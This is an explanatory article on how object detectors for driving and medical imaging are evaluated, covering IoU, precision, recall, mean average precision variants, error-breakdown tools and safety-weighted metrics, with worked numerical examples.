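# Object detection in vehicles and medicine: mean average precision, failure on unfamiliar inputs, and safety assurance

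## What an object detector does and how its errors are counted

An object detector is a learned model, nearly always a neural network, that finds the objects of interest in an image or other sensor recording, draws a box around each one and names it. Carmakers use detectors to locate pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles around a car. Hospitals use them to mark possible polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn cancerous, on live colonoscopy video. In both settings, a missed object can lead to injury. Engineers, regulators and doctors disagree about what would show that a detector is good enough: a high score on a shared test, a score weighted by harm, a documented safety argument, or results in actual use. All four rely at some point on counts of what the detector found and missed, and those counts depend on definitions that are not as obvious as they seem.

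### Outputs and training

A camera-based detector takes in an image as a grid of pixel values. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, which the survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) writes as triples (b, c, p). The box is usually a rectangle with sides parallel to the image's edges, the class comes from a list ("pedestrian", "bicycle"), and the confidence score is a number between 0 and 1. A detector can produce hundreds of boxes for one image, most with scores near zero. Whoever deploys the detector picks a confidence threshold, called the operating point, and the system discards every box that scores below it.

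A detector learns from images that people have labelled. For Pascal VOC, a yearly competition that ran until 2012, annotators drew a box around every instance of twenty classes of object. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues report in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* that boxes from online crowd workers were not good enough, so trained annotators drew them and a second annotator checked each image. Checking eventually took about half of the annotators' time. These boxes and labels are the ground truth, but they involve some judgement, since there is more than one reasonable way to draw a box around a person with outstretched arms.

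During training, the network repeatedly predicts boxes for labelled images, a formula called the loss measures how far the predictions are from the labels in position and class, and the software adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. Before computing the loss, the software must match predictions to labelled objects. This step can fail for very small objects, which can include a pedestrian far down the road. YOLO26, a 2026 member of a widely used family of fast detectors, has an output branch that makes 8,400 predictions per image, each tied to a point on a grid. The usual rule considers only predictions whose grid point falls inside the object's box. YOLO26's developers, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, explain in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) that a very small box may contain no grid point, in which case the object contributes nothing to training. They enlarge tiny boxes only when selecting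 predictions and keep the true box as the target.

Developers also enlarge a training set by flipping, cropping and recolouring its images. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) advise against flipping images upside down when training a self-driving car to detect people, because a network trained on inverted people may mistake a reflection in a puddle for a person.

### Duplicate boxes

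Many networks produce several boxes for the same object. The standard remedy is non-maximum suppression (NMS), which sorts the boxes by confidence, keeps the top one, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. A high limit leaves duplicates, while a low one can delete the box of a second pedestrian walking close beside the first. *GTR* (2026), a paper on fast detection networks, times recent YOLO models with an overlap limit of 0.7, a confidence floor of 0.001 and a cap of 300 boxes per image.

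Some newer detectors do without NMS. YOLO26 has a second output branch, trained with exactly one prediction matched to each labelled object. This branch outputs at most 300 boxes and needs no NMS. Jocher and colleagues keep the older branch as an option because it is usually slightly more accurate.

Such details affect published results. Robinson and colleagues measured a score of 49.7 for a mid-sized YOLOv11 model on COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs, but its developers had reported 51.5. They think the gap probably arose because the developers ran one form of NMS for the test and another in the version people deploy. Robinson's team builds a competing detector, but others can easily check the discrepancy.

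### The main families

Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might hold an object, then classify and refine each region. Single-stage detectors, of which YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is the best known, skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes across the whole image in one pass. This makes them fast. The five sizes of YOLO26 take between 1.7 and 11.8 milliseconds per image on a modest data-centre graphics processor. Transformer-based detectors, which began with DETR in 2020, start from a fixed number of learned queries that each yield one object or none, so they need no NMS. Early versions were accurate but slow, but real-time versions now compete with YOLO on both speed and accuracy. Most of these models can output only the classes they were trained on, a limitation that *Enhancing Open-Vocabulary Object Detection through Multi-Level Fine-Grained Visual-Language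 Alignment* (2026) calls closed-set. Text-prompted detectors such as Grounding DINO and SAM 3 instead accept a typed phrase and return the matching objects. SAM 3 runs each phrase as a separate query against the image, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), so computing time grows with the number of phrases.

A car needs the distance to each object, which a 2D box in a photograph doesn't give. 3D detectors therefore output boxes in metres, with a position, size and heading, from camera images or from lidar, a scanner that measures range with laser pulses. Many now represent each 3D object as a transformer query, and *Deep Learning Perspective of Scene Understanding in Autonomous Robots* (2025) describes versions that combine camera, lidar and radar data. A car with several cameras must also match boxes that show the same object in different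 views. *SimPB++* (2026) does this by relating the boxes to a shared bird's-eye-view map.

### Measuring overlap

A test program scores a detector by comparing its boxes with the ground truth. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

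For example, a pedestrian's labelled box might be 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box might be the same size but shifted sideways by 8 pixels. The boxes overlap by 32 × 100 = 3,200 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,200 = 4,800 pixels, so the IoU is 3,200/4,800, or 0.67. The predicted box counts as a match at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

If a box w pixels wide shifts only sideways, by d pixels, then IoU = (w − d)/(w + d). The 40-pixel pedestrian's box can therefore shift about 13 pixels and still meet a threshold of 0.5, a little under 6 pixels at 0.75, and only 1 pixel at 0.95, the strictest threshold that COCO uses. By the same formula, NMS with a limit of 0.7 merges two pedestrians of this size if their boxes lie within 7 pixels of each other.

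The same shift lowers the IoU more when the object is small. If the pedestrian is farther away and only 10 pixels wide, the 8-pixel shift reduces it to 2/18, or 0.11. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which describes another large benchmark, gives the example of a 20-by-20 box around a 10-by-10 object. The box is off by only a few pixels on each side, but the IoU is 100/400, or 0.25, which fails the usual threshold. The ImageNet organisers therefore let the threshold vary with the size of the labelled box.

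### From overlaps to hits, misses and false alarms

Several predictions can overlap one object enough to pass the IoU threshold, so counting errors also requires a rule for matching predictions to objects. *Seeing without Looking* (2019) describes COCO's procedure, which takes the detector's boxes from most to least confident. It pairs each with the labelled box of highest IoU, provided that the classes agree, the IoU reaches the threshold and no earlier prediction has taken that labelled box. A paired prediction counts as a hit (true positive), an unpaired prediction as a false alarm, and an unpaired labelled object as a miss. Pascal VOC also counts duplicates as false alarms, so five boxes on one object give one hit and four false alarms.

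Precision is the share of output boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Suppose a street scene holds four pedestrians, A to D, and the detector puts out five boxes:

- one on A, with confidence 0.95 and IoU 0.85
- one on B, with confidence 0.90 and IoU 0.67
- a second one on A, with confidence 0.60 and IoU 0.70
- one on C, with confidence 0.40 and IoU 0.80
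- one on a postbox, with confidence 0.30

Pedestrian D gets no box. Four reasonable ways of counting give four different results.

| Rule | Correct boxes | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU threshold 0.5, all boxes | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| IoU threshold 0.75, all boxes | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| IoU threshold 0.5, confidence at least 0.7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
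| IoU threshold 0.5, duplicates accepted | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Raising the confidence threshold in this example removes both false alarms but also makes the detector miss pedestrian C. A precision or recall figure therefore means little without the threshold used to measure it. Average precision, the usual benchmark score, summarises the trade-off between precision and recall over all confidence thresholds.

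Object detection has no count of true negatives, the times a detector correctly outputs nothing. Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections*, points out that a list of objects represents empty space only implicitly, so true negatives cannot be counted. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that a medical test correctly clears, therefore has no direct equivalent at the level of boxes.

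COCO repeats the matching at ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and the same box can count as correct at one threshold and as a false alarm at another. Suppose a detector draws two boxes around one pedestrian, and the box with the higher confidence score has an IoU of 0.67 while the other has an IoU of 0.80. At a threshold of 0.5, the higher-scoring box is matched to the pedestrian and the other counts as a false alarm. At 0.75, the higher-scoring box becomes the false alarm because its IoU is too low, and the other box is matched instead.

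Two miss rates are comparable only if they were counted under the same rules, and driving benchmarks differ in theirs. Some match 3D boxes by the distance between their centres, others by IoU. Hoss describes a perception system that detects only the rear end of a truck. If the truck is 12 metres long and the predicted box covers the last 4, the centres are 4 metres apart and the IoU is at most 0.33. The pair fails both a 2-metre limit and a 0.5 IoU threshold, so it counts as one miss and one false alarm. Yet the rear end is the part that matters to a car driving behind the truck, and the detector placed it correctly. A looser rule would accept the truck, but it could also pair a stray box with an unrelated cyclist nearby. Testers must also decide whether a cyclist hidden behind the truck counts as a miss, and how far from the road a pedestrian can be before the test excludes them. Pascal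 VOC excludes objects that its annotators marked as "difficult", for instance because they were small or badly lit.

### Where the detector sits

In a conventional self-driving system, the detector is one step in a sequence. It turns each frame of data from cameras, lidar and radar into a list of objects. A tracker matches objects across frames, so that a pedestrian detected in successive frames is treated as one person with a speed. A prediction module estimates where that person will be in the next few seconds, and a planner chooses the car's path and speed. Some newer systems combine several of these steps in one network.

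A tracker can compensate for some of the detector's errors. It may keep track of a pedestrian through a frame or two in which the detector produced no box, and it may ignore a false alarm that lasts a single frame. Longer gaps are harder to compensate for. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers about 14 metres a second, so if a detector that runs ten times a second misses a pedestrian in ten consecutive frames, the car travels about 14 metres in which it could have been braking.

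The detector's importance depends partly on who is watching the road. In driver assistance, the software steers, brakes or does both, and a human driver must supervise it throughout and is responsible for noticing what it misses. In driverless operation, no person in the car has that duty, and the system must handle its own failures within its operational design domain, which is the roads, weather and speeds it is meant for. SAE International, an engineering standards body, numbers the levels of automation from 0 to 5. Level 2 is assistance that both steers and controls speed. At Level 3, the human may stop watching but must take over when the system signals. Level 4 is driverless operation within a limited domain.

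The chain from detection to action is shorter in a clinic. Computer-aided detection software draws a box on the screen around a suspected lesion, and a clinician looks at the spot and decides whether to remove it, take a sample or move on. A false alarm distracts the clinician and sometimes leads to an unnecessary procedure. If the software misses a lesion, the clinician may still spot it. Here too, recall depends on whether frames or polyps are counted. If a polyp stays in view for five seconds of video at 25 frames a second and the detector marks it in 50 of the 125 frames, recall per frame is 0.40. The polyp still counts as found, and the clinician had a total of two seconds to notice the box.

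### When the data change

All of these counts come from a particular set of test images. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. It takes at least three forms, which can occur together.

An object can belong to a class the detector was trained on and still look unlike the training images. For example, a detector trained on daytime photographs may be used at night or in fog, where pedestrians have lower contrast and blurred outlines.

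A detector's precision, the share of its marks that are correct, depends on how common the object is, even when the objects themselves look the same. Suppose software marks 90% of the images that contain a lesion and wrongly marks 5% of those that do not. On 10,000 test images, half of them with lesions, it produces 4,500 correct marks and 250 false ones, so its precision is 95%. In a clinic where one image in a hundred shows a lesion, the same software produces 90 correct marks and 495 false ones per 10,000 images, so its precision is only 15%. Its recall, the share of lesion images it marks, is 90% in both settings. Benchmarks also have their own object frequencies. For example, the training and validation images of Pascal VOC 2012 contain 10,129 labelled people and 637 buses. Robinson and colleagues found that detectors tuned to COCO, including YOLOv8, do poorly on datasets that differ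 from it in features such as the number of objects per image.

A detector can also encounter kinds of object it was not trained to recognize. Pascal VOC's twenty classes include cow, horse and sheep but not deer. When a deer steps into the road, a detector trained on those classes can mislabel it as a horse or miss it entirely. The benchmark would reveal little of this problem because its ground truth doesn't include deer, so missing one carries no penalty, although labelling it a horse counts as a false alarm. Text-prompted detectors ease the problem, since an operator can add "deer" to the list without retraining. They work well without further training on common categories such as cars, trucks and pedestrians, but Robinson and colleagues note that they still have trouble with classes that were rare or absent in their web training data.

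## The case for mean average precision

Most people who build object detectors judge them first by mean average precision (mAP). This is a single number between 0 and 1 (many papers multiply it by 100) that reflects how many objects a detector finds, how many of its boxes are right and how closely the boxes fit. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) proposes a different measure for safety-critical uses, but acknowledges that the field considers average precision the most suitable for ranking detectors.

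Supporters value mAP partly because it needs no confidence threshold. Each model has its own scale of confidence, so a threshold of 0.5 can be strict for one and lenient for another. Average precision depends only on how a detector ranks its boxes, so a laboratory can compare two models without first tuning a threshold for each. *Match One, Learn with Graph* (2026), a paper on detectors that use learned queries, uses mAP as its main measure because it covers both classification and box placement across operating points.

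Laboratories can also compare their mAP scores because they use the same images, labels and scoring program. According to Ultralytics, the company behind YOLO26, COCO's organisers withhold the labels of 20,288 test images, so developers have to send their predictions to a server for scoring. The survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) credits yearly challenges and public leaderboards with making COCO's version of mAP the field's standard measure.

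Supporters can also point to the progress developers made while optimising for mean average precision. *DS-Det* (2025) lists detectors that all use ResNet-50, an older image-processing network, so most of the difference between them comes from the detection method. DETR (2020) scored 42.0 on COCO after 500 passes through the training images, while DDQ DETR (2023) scored 51.3 after 12. The score on small objects rose from 20.5 to 33.5. The gain was 12.2 points when boxes had to reach an IoU of 0.75 and 6.2 points when 0.5 was enough, which suggests that much of the progress came from drawing tighter boxes.

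Some people also treat mAP as a safety measure. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it under robustness and safety. According to the entry, a high score reflects reliable detection under typical conditions, which indirectly helps people avoid models that make harmful errors. The OECD says it does not vet or endorse entries. Performance under typical conditions is also weak evidence of robustness, which engineers usually take to mean reliable performance on altered inputs, such as images with fog or glare.

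### Calculating average precision

Suppose a set of test images contains five pedestrians and a detector outputs seven pedestrian boxes. The scoring program lists the boxes from all the images together in order of confidence, highest first. It marks each box as a hit or a false alarm, here at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and then goes down the list, recalculating precision and recall after each box.

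| Rank | Result | IoU | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hit | 0.90 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 2 | hit | 0.90 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 3 | false alarm | – | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 4 | hit | 0.80 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 5 | false alarm | – | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 6 | false alarm | – | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 7 | hit | 0.60 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

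The fifth pedestrian has no box, so recall stops at 0.80. Precision drops with each false alarm and rises with later hits, which gives the precision-recall curve a sawtooth shape. Scoring programs smooth the curve by interpolation, taking the precision at recall r to be the highest precision at r or any greater recall. In the example, interpolated precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.4, then 0.75 up to 0.6, then 0.571 up to 0.8, and 0 beyond that.

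Average precision (AP) is the average height of this curve, and benchmarks calculate it in three ways:

- The area under the curve is 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.571 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.664.
- The 11-point rule averages the precision at recalls of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Five points have a precision of 1.00, two have 0.75, two have 0.571 and two have 0, so AP is 7.643/11 = 0.695.
- COCO's 101-point rule does the same at steps of 0.01. The counts are 41, 20, 20 and 20 points, so AP is 67.43/101 = 0.668.

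Ceccarelli and Montecchi write AP without interpolation, as the sum of (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ, where Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision at the nth threshold. This formula also gives 0.664 here, because precision never rises from one hit to the next. A false alarm adds no recall, so its term is zero, and it lowers AP only by reducing the precision of the hits ranked below it.

The 11-point result is three points higher than the area under the precision-recall curve for the same boxes. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *One Metric to Measure them All*, found that the choice of approximation can significantly affect AP. Scores from benchmarks with different rules are therefore not comparable, even if they are all called mAP.

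### From Pascal VOC to nuScenes

Pascal VOC's organisers calculated AP for each of their twenty classes at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and took the mean. They used the 11-point rule until 2009 and the area under the precision-recall curve from 2010.

COCO, released in 2014, has 80 classes and a stricter test of box placement. Its program calculates AP at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results. In the pedestrian example, all four hits count at thresholds up to 0.60, for an AP of 0.668. From 0.65 to 0.80, the box at rank 7 becomes a false alarm and AP falls to 0.554. At 0.85 and 0.90, only the two best boxes still match, and AP is 0.406. At 0.95, no boxes match and AP is 0. The average is (3 × 0.668 + 4 × 0.554 + 2 × 0.406 + 0)/10, or 0.503. The COCO score is the average of this figure and those of the other 79 classes, so a score of 50 doesn't mean the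 detector finds half the objects.

COCO's program counts at most 100 boxes per image and also reports AP by object size. *DERA* (2026), which applies the same measures to X-ray images of luggage, gives the size limits as less than 32 × 32 pixels for small objects and at least 96 × 96 for large ones. A pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 25 tall counts as small.

LVIS uses COCO's images with labels for more than 1,200 classes, most of them rare. Annotators could not check every image for every class, so the scoring program ignores a predicted box if nobody checked that image for the box's class. LVIS reports separate scores for rare, common and frequent classes.

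nuScenes, a driving benchmark, scores 3D boxes. It matches them to labelled objects by the distance between their centres on the ground, at limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and averages AP over these limits and over classes. This is more forgiving of small position errors than IoU. If a person takes up half a metre by half a metre seen from above, a box displaced sideways by 0.6 metres has an IoU of 0 but still matches at three of the four limits. The calculation leaves out the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 0.1, which Ceccarelli and Montecchi explain as a way to reduce noise.

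Centre distance doesn't measure a box's size or heading, so nuScenes adds five error terms for matched boxes, covering position, size, heading, velocity and attributes such as whether a car is parked or moving. Results tables such as Papers With Code 2's *Object Detection* list these errors beside mAP. The nuScenes detection score is [5 × mAP + the sum of (1 − min(1, error))]/10, so mAP has half the weight and each error term has a tenth.

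### The best COCO scores

The highest well-documented score on COCO's 5,000 validation images is 66.1, from *DINOv3* (2025), which processed each image at several resolutions. *DINOv3* trained a detector of 100 million parameters on top of a network of 7 billion parameters, which had learned from unlabelled images and was kept unchanged. With one pass per image, the system scored 65.6, and its four rivals in the same comparison scored between 64.1 and 65.4.

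Scylla, which sells video-surveillance software, claims first place on the withheld test images with a score of 66.2. Its copy of the leaderboard includes that entry, from December 2025, and others going back to July 2023. The top four scores all round to 66. Wizwand's *object detection* page, a collection of benchmark results, lists 68.3 for a model called "Diff. Detector". The 68.3 needs checking, because the page also lists 74 for a baseline of the segmentation model SAM, which suggests that it mixes results from different tests.

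Detectors fast enough for a car score lower. Ultralytics reports scores of 40.9 to 57.5 for its YOLO26 models. *EdgeCrafter* (2026) lists the large version of RF-DETR at 56.5, with each image taking 7.4 milliseconds to process. That model scores 73.9 on large objects but 39.0 on small ones, so its overall score is a poor guide to how well it detects a distant pedestrian.

mAP no longer separates the top systems well. The *DINOv3* paper calls performance on COCO mostly saturated, and the best two single-pass scores in its comparison differ by 0.2 points. Robinson and colleagues found a much larger gap when they measured a single YOLOv11 model, scoring it 1.8 points below the developers' figure. The ranking also depends on how much weight goes to tight boxes. Scylla's entry ranks first overall but fourth at an IoU threshold of 0.5, which accepts looser boxes.

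Test images are also a sample, and a different 5,000 would give a slightly different score. *GRAIN* (2026), a paper on giving detectors a second look at parts of an image, estimates this uncertainty by bootstrapping. It redraws the test images at random 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between two methods each time. If a new method wins in nearly all redraws, its lead is unlikely to come from the choice of images. The *DINOv3* comparison includes no such estimate of uncertainty, so its 0.2-point lead is weak evidence that one system is better.

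### Separating the kinds of error

Detectors with the same AP can have different faults. Oksuz and colleagues illustrate this with three sets of boxes for one COCO photograph. The first set includes many false alarms, the second misses objects, and the boxes in the third fit loosely, but AP is the same for all three. A developer who sees only the score can't tell which fault to fix.

Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, offer a tool that breaks the score down. It sorts errors into six types:

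- right place, wrong class
- right class, but a poorly placed box (IoU between 0.1 and 0.5)
- wrong class and a poorly placed box
- a duplicate box on an object already found
- a box on background
- a missed object that none of the other types explains

For each type of error, the program corrects all errors of that type, leaves the rest alone and recalculates AP. The rise in AP shows how much those errors lowered the detector's score.

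The same method works for two broad groups of errors, false alarms and misses. In the pedestrian example, deleting the three false alarms raises AP from 0.664 to 0.800. To correct misses, the program removes the missed pedestrian from the count of real objects, which raises AP to 0.830. The missed pedestrian lowers AP slightly more than the three false alarms together. Correcting both groups at once raises AP by 0.336, to 1, which is more than the sum of the separate gains of 0.136 and 0.166.

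An older analysis tool supplied with COCO corrects error types one after another and keeps each correction in place. Bolya and colleagues show that this exaggerates the importance of whichever type it corrects last. When they swapped the order of two corrections, the apparent importance of background errors fell sharply, although the detector's output was the same.

TIDE can reveal changes that don't show up in the total. Bolya's team examined a modification to Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector that also outlines objects. The modification was meant to give well-placed outlines higher confidence. AP for the outlines at an IoU of 0.5 rose by only 0.2 points. The AP lost to placement errors fell by 1.5 points, as intended, but the AP lost to wrong classes rose by 0.4 points and the AP lost to background errors rose by 0.7.

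The tool also shows how strongly COCO's average favours tight boxes. Mask R-CNN's AP for boxes is 61.7 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but 49.7 at 0.7 and 12.0 at 0.9. Poorly placed boxes lower its AP by 6.2 points at 0.5 and 55.1 points at 0.9. Bolya and colleagues argue that how much box placement should count depends on the use, since a robot hand needs precise boxes, whereas a doctor can correct the position of a tumour mark as long as the software found the tumour.

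*What's in the Black Box?* (2022) objects that TIDE describes errors without explaining them. TIDE examines only the final boxes, and the paper traces most of what TIDE labels as placement errors to the part of the network that assigns classes. A developer who responded by improving box placement could be working on the wrong component.

### Rare classes and wrong labels

mAP is a mean over classes, so every class has the same weight, however many objects it contains. In Pascal VOC's training and validation images, people outnumber buses by about 16 to 1. If the test images have similar proportions, one bus affects the score as much as about 16 people. Equal weighting stops developers from ignoring uncommon classes, which may be what a researcher wants, but it can be misleading for a car. With COCO's 80 classes, a 40-point drop in AP for people, on a 100-point scale, lowers mAP by only half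 a point.

Scores for rare classes are also unstable. Oksuz and colleagues note that the median class had only nine labelled objects in the 5,000 LVIS images that the dataset's creators analysed. With nine objects, finding or missing one can change the AP for that class by up to 0.11. Interpolation makes this worse because a few widely spaced points determine the whole curve.

LVIS partly addresses this by reporting separate scores by class frequency. *Dynamic-DINO* (2025) lists two versions of YOLO-World, a text-prompted detector, trained on different data. Adding image-caption data raised AP on rare classes from 22.6 to 25.3, but the overall score fell from 33.0 to 32.9 and AP on frequent classes stayed at 35.8. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have missed the improvement on rare classes. Rare classes are still harder for newer systems. *DeCo-DETR* (2026) reports an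 AP of 29.4 on them and 35.2 overall.

The cap on boxes per image also disadvantages rare classes, since boxes from common classes can use up the allowance. Oksuz and colleagues describe fixed AP, a proposal by Dave and others to limit the number of boxes per class instead, but note that the result still depends on the limit chosen.

Wrong labels distort AP most when the detector is confident. Suppose annotators overlooked a sixth pedestrian in the example, and the detector found that person with higher confidence than any other. The program would count this detection as a false alarm at the top of the list, and AP would fall from 0.664 to 0.487. If the pedestrian had been labeled correctly, AP would have risen to 0.738.

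Bad labels are common in COCO. Bolya and colleagues inspected Mask R-CNN's most confident apparent mistakes and attributed 30 of the top 100 placement errors and 50 of the top 100 background errors to bad labels. Some were oversights, such as unlabelled doughnuts in a tray, and others were matters of judgement, such as whether a mannequin is a person. These labelling errors limit the score any detector can reach, though nobody has measured that limit. They may also favour a detector that has learned the annotators' habits over one that finds more real objects. Correcting the labels is slow, but a detector's most confident apparent mistakes are a good place to start.

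### Low-ranked false alarms and thresholds

Suppose the pedestrian detector outputs another hundred false alarms, all ranked below the last hit. Precision over the whole list drops from 0.57 to 4/107, or 0.04, but AP stays at 0.664 because no hit comes after the new boxes. If the detector then found the fifth pedestrian at rank 108, AP would rise to 0.674. Developers who want a high score therefore have an incentive to output as many boxes as the benchmark allows.

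AP is also insensitive to the confidence values themselves, because it uses only their order. If the seven boxes have scores between 0.52 and 0.95, all of them pass a threshold of 0.5. If the developer halves every score, none pass and the detector misses all five pedestrians, but AP stays the same. AP therefore does not measure calibration, the agreement between confidence scores and how often the detector is right.

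Supporters of mAP can reply that these features are deliberate. Whoever deploys the detector will set a threshold that removes the low-ranked boxes, and ignoring the confidence values makes models with different confidence scales comparable. This is a good defence of mAP as a tool for choosing between designs, but a weaker one of mAP as evidence about a deployed system, which runs at one threshold and has a single rate of misses and of false alarms.

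Some newer vision-language models, which generate text in response to images, can write out boxes as coordinates but provide no confidence scores. *Youtu-VL* (2026) uses the area of each box as its confidence when calculating mAP, so a nearby lorry ranks above a distant pedestrian regardless of which detection is more certain. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which needs no ranking.

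Researchers in pedestrian detection often report misses at set rates of false alarms. *GRAIN*, for example, uses the log-average miss rate on CrowdHuman, a benchmark of crowded scenes. This measure averages the share of people missed, on a logarithmic scale, as false alarms rise from 0.01 to 1 per image. For a deployed detector, a tester can also report precision and recall at the threshold in use. The tester should choose that threshold on separate images, since tuning it to the test images would overstate the detector's performance.

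Oksuz and colleagues propose the localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error, which they introduced in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), both to score a detector and to choose its threshold. At a given threshold,

LRP = [sum over hits of (1 − IoU)/(1 − τ) + false alarms + misses] / (hits + false alarms + misses),

where τ is the IoU needed for a match, usually 0.5. A false alarm or a miss counts as one full error. A hit counts as a partial error, from 0 for a perfect box to 1 for a box that barely matches. The optimal LRP error is the lowest value that any threshold gives, so lower is better. The table compares it with the other measures for the pedestrian example.

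| Boxes kept | Hits | False alarms | Misses | AP (area) | F1 | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| top 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| all 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| all 7 and 100 more false alarms | 4 | 103 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

AP never falls as the list gets longer. F1 and LRP both penalise the hundred extra false alarms, but F1 is the same for four boxes and for seven, while LRP is lowest for four. Its components describe the errors at the four-box threshold: the hits have an average IoU of 0.87, a quarter of the boxes are false alarms, and the detector misses two of the five pedestrians. Oksuz and colleagues found that the best threshold differs between classes, although developers commonly use one threshold for all classes.

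The optimal LRP error still has some of AP's weaknesses. It uses only the best threshold, so a hundred false alarms below that threshold change neither it nor AP. Detectors that make different errors can also have the same total. In Oksuz and colleagues' example, the LRP error is 0.50 both for a detector with no misses but 50% false alarms and for one with no false alarms that misses half of the objects, so only the error's components distinguish them.

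The threshold that LRP selects here also discards a correct detection of a pedestrian to avoid two false alarms, because the formula weights misses and false alarms equally. Oksuz and colleagues allow users to change the weights. If each miss counted as five errors, the total error would be 11.8 for four boxes and 9.6 for seven, so keeping all seven would be better.

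## The case for weighting errors by the harm they could cause

Suppose a laboratory tests two detectors on images that show 100 pedestrians and 100 cars. The first finds everything except a pedestrian standing in the road 8 metres ahead. The second finds everything except a parked car 80 metres away in a side street. Neither produces any false alarms. Each detector has an AP of 1.00 for one class and 0.99 for the other, so both have an mAP of 0.995. But the first detector's error could cause more harm, because at 30 kilometres an hour the car carrying the camera would reach the pedestrian in about a second.

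Critics of mAP argue that a metric for a safety task should score these two detectors differently. Some weight each object by how likely it is to get in the car's way, some estimate the injuries a miss could cause, and some change how they measure overlap. Others compare the paths a planner chooses with and without the detector's errors. Most of this work concerns driving, where datasets record each object's position and speed. But medical studies make a related choice when they count lesions rather than video frames.

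### Weighting objects by how close they will come

Ceccarelli and Montecchi give each object a criticality weight between 0 and 1. They assume that the car and the object both keep their current velocity, and calculate the object's distance now (d), the smallest distance the two will reach (r) and the time until they reach it (t). The tester sets a cut-off for each quantity, beyond which it adds nothing to the weight:

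κd = max(0, 1 − (d/Dmax)²)

κr = max(0, 1 − (r/Rmax)²)

κt = max(0, 1 − (t/Tmax)²)

κ = 1 − (1 − κd)(1 − κr)(1 − κt)

The last line means that one high value is enough for a high weight. One of the paper's examples uses cut-offs of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds. With those cut-offs and a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, the pedestrian straight ahead has r = 0, so κr is 1 and the weight is 1. If the moving car will pass no closer than 25 metres to the parked car, the parked car lies beyond all three cut-offs and its weight is 0.

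Precision and recall then add up weights instead of counting boxes:

safety-weighted recall = (sum of κ′ over hits) / (sum of κ over hits and misses)

reliability-weighted precision = (sum of κ over hits) / (sum of κ′ over hits and false alarms)

κ comes from the labelled position and velocity, and κ′ from the detector's estimates. Both measures have a maximum of 1. The precision term gives the largest penalty to false alarms close to the car, because they can cause needless braking. In a scene with three objects with weights of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, a detector that misses only the object with the largest weight has a weighted recall of 0.7/1.7, or 0.41, while one that misses only the object with the smallest weight has 1.6/1.7, or 0.94. Ordinary recall is 0.67 for both.

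With κ′ in the recall formula, a detector can miss an object and still reach the maximum weighted recall of 1. The second detector would do so if it placed the middle object too near the car and so gave it a weight of 0.9, raising the sum over hits to 1.9.

Critical Average Precision is AP calculated from these two measures. Ceccarelli and Montecchi computed it for nine 3D detectors, seven using lidar and two using cameras, on the 150 validation sequences of nuScenes. They scored only car detection and tried 1,500 combinations of cut-offs. When a box's centre had to lie within 0.5 metres of the labelled centre, ranking the detectors by Critical Average Precision gave a different order from ranking them by AP for 567 combinations (38%). With a limit of 4 metres, the order differed for 1,425 (95%).

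The score differences that produce these changes are small. The table compares REG1.6, the lidar detector with the highest AP, with its closest rival, SSNREG.

| Match limit | REG1.6, AP | SSNREG, AP | REG1.6, critical AP | SSNREG, critical AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.7895 | 0.7903 |
| 1 m | 0.837 | 0.835 | 0.8769 | 0.8806 |
| 2 m | 0.874 | 0.872 | 0.8837 | 0.8912 |
| 4 m | 0.889 | 0.886 | 0.9264 | 0.9293 |

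SSNREG overtakes REG1.6 every time, but by less than 0.01, and the paper's cut-offs were chosen from among those that changed the ranking most. The paper gives no margins of error. The large gaps between detectors remain. At the 0.5-metre limit, the better camera detector has a critical AP of 0.27, while every lidar detector has at least 0.75. The weights therefore matter mainly when a developer is choosing between detectors that already have similar scores.

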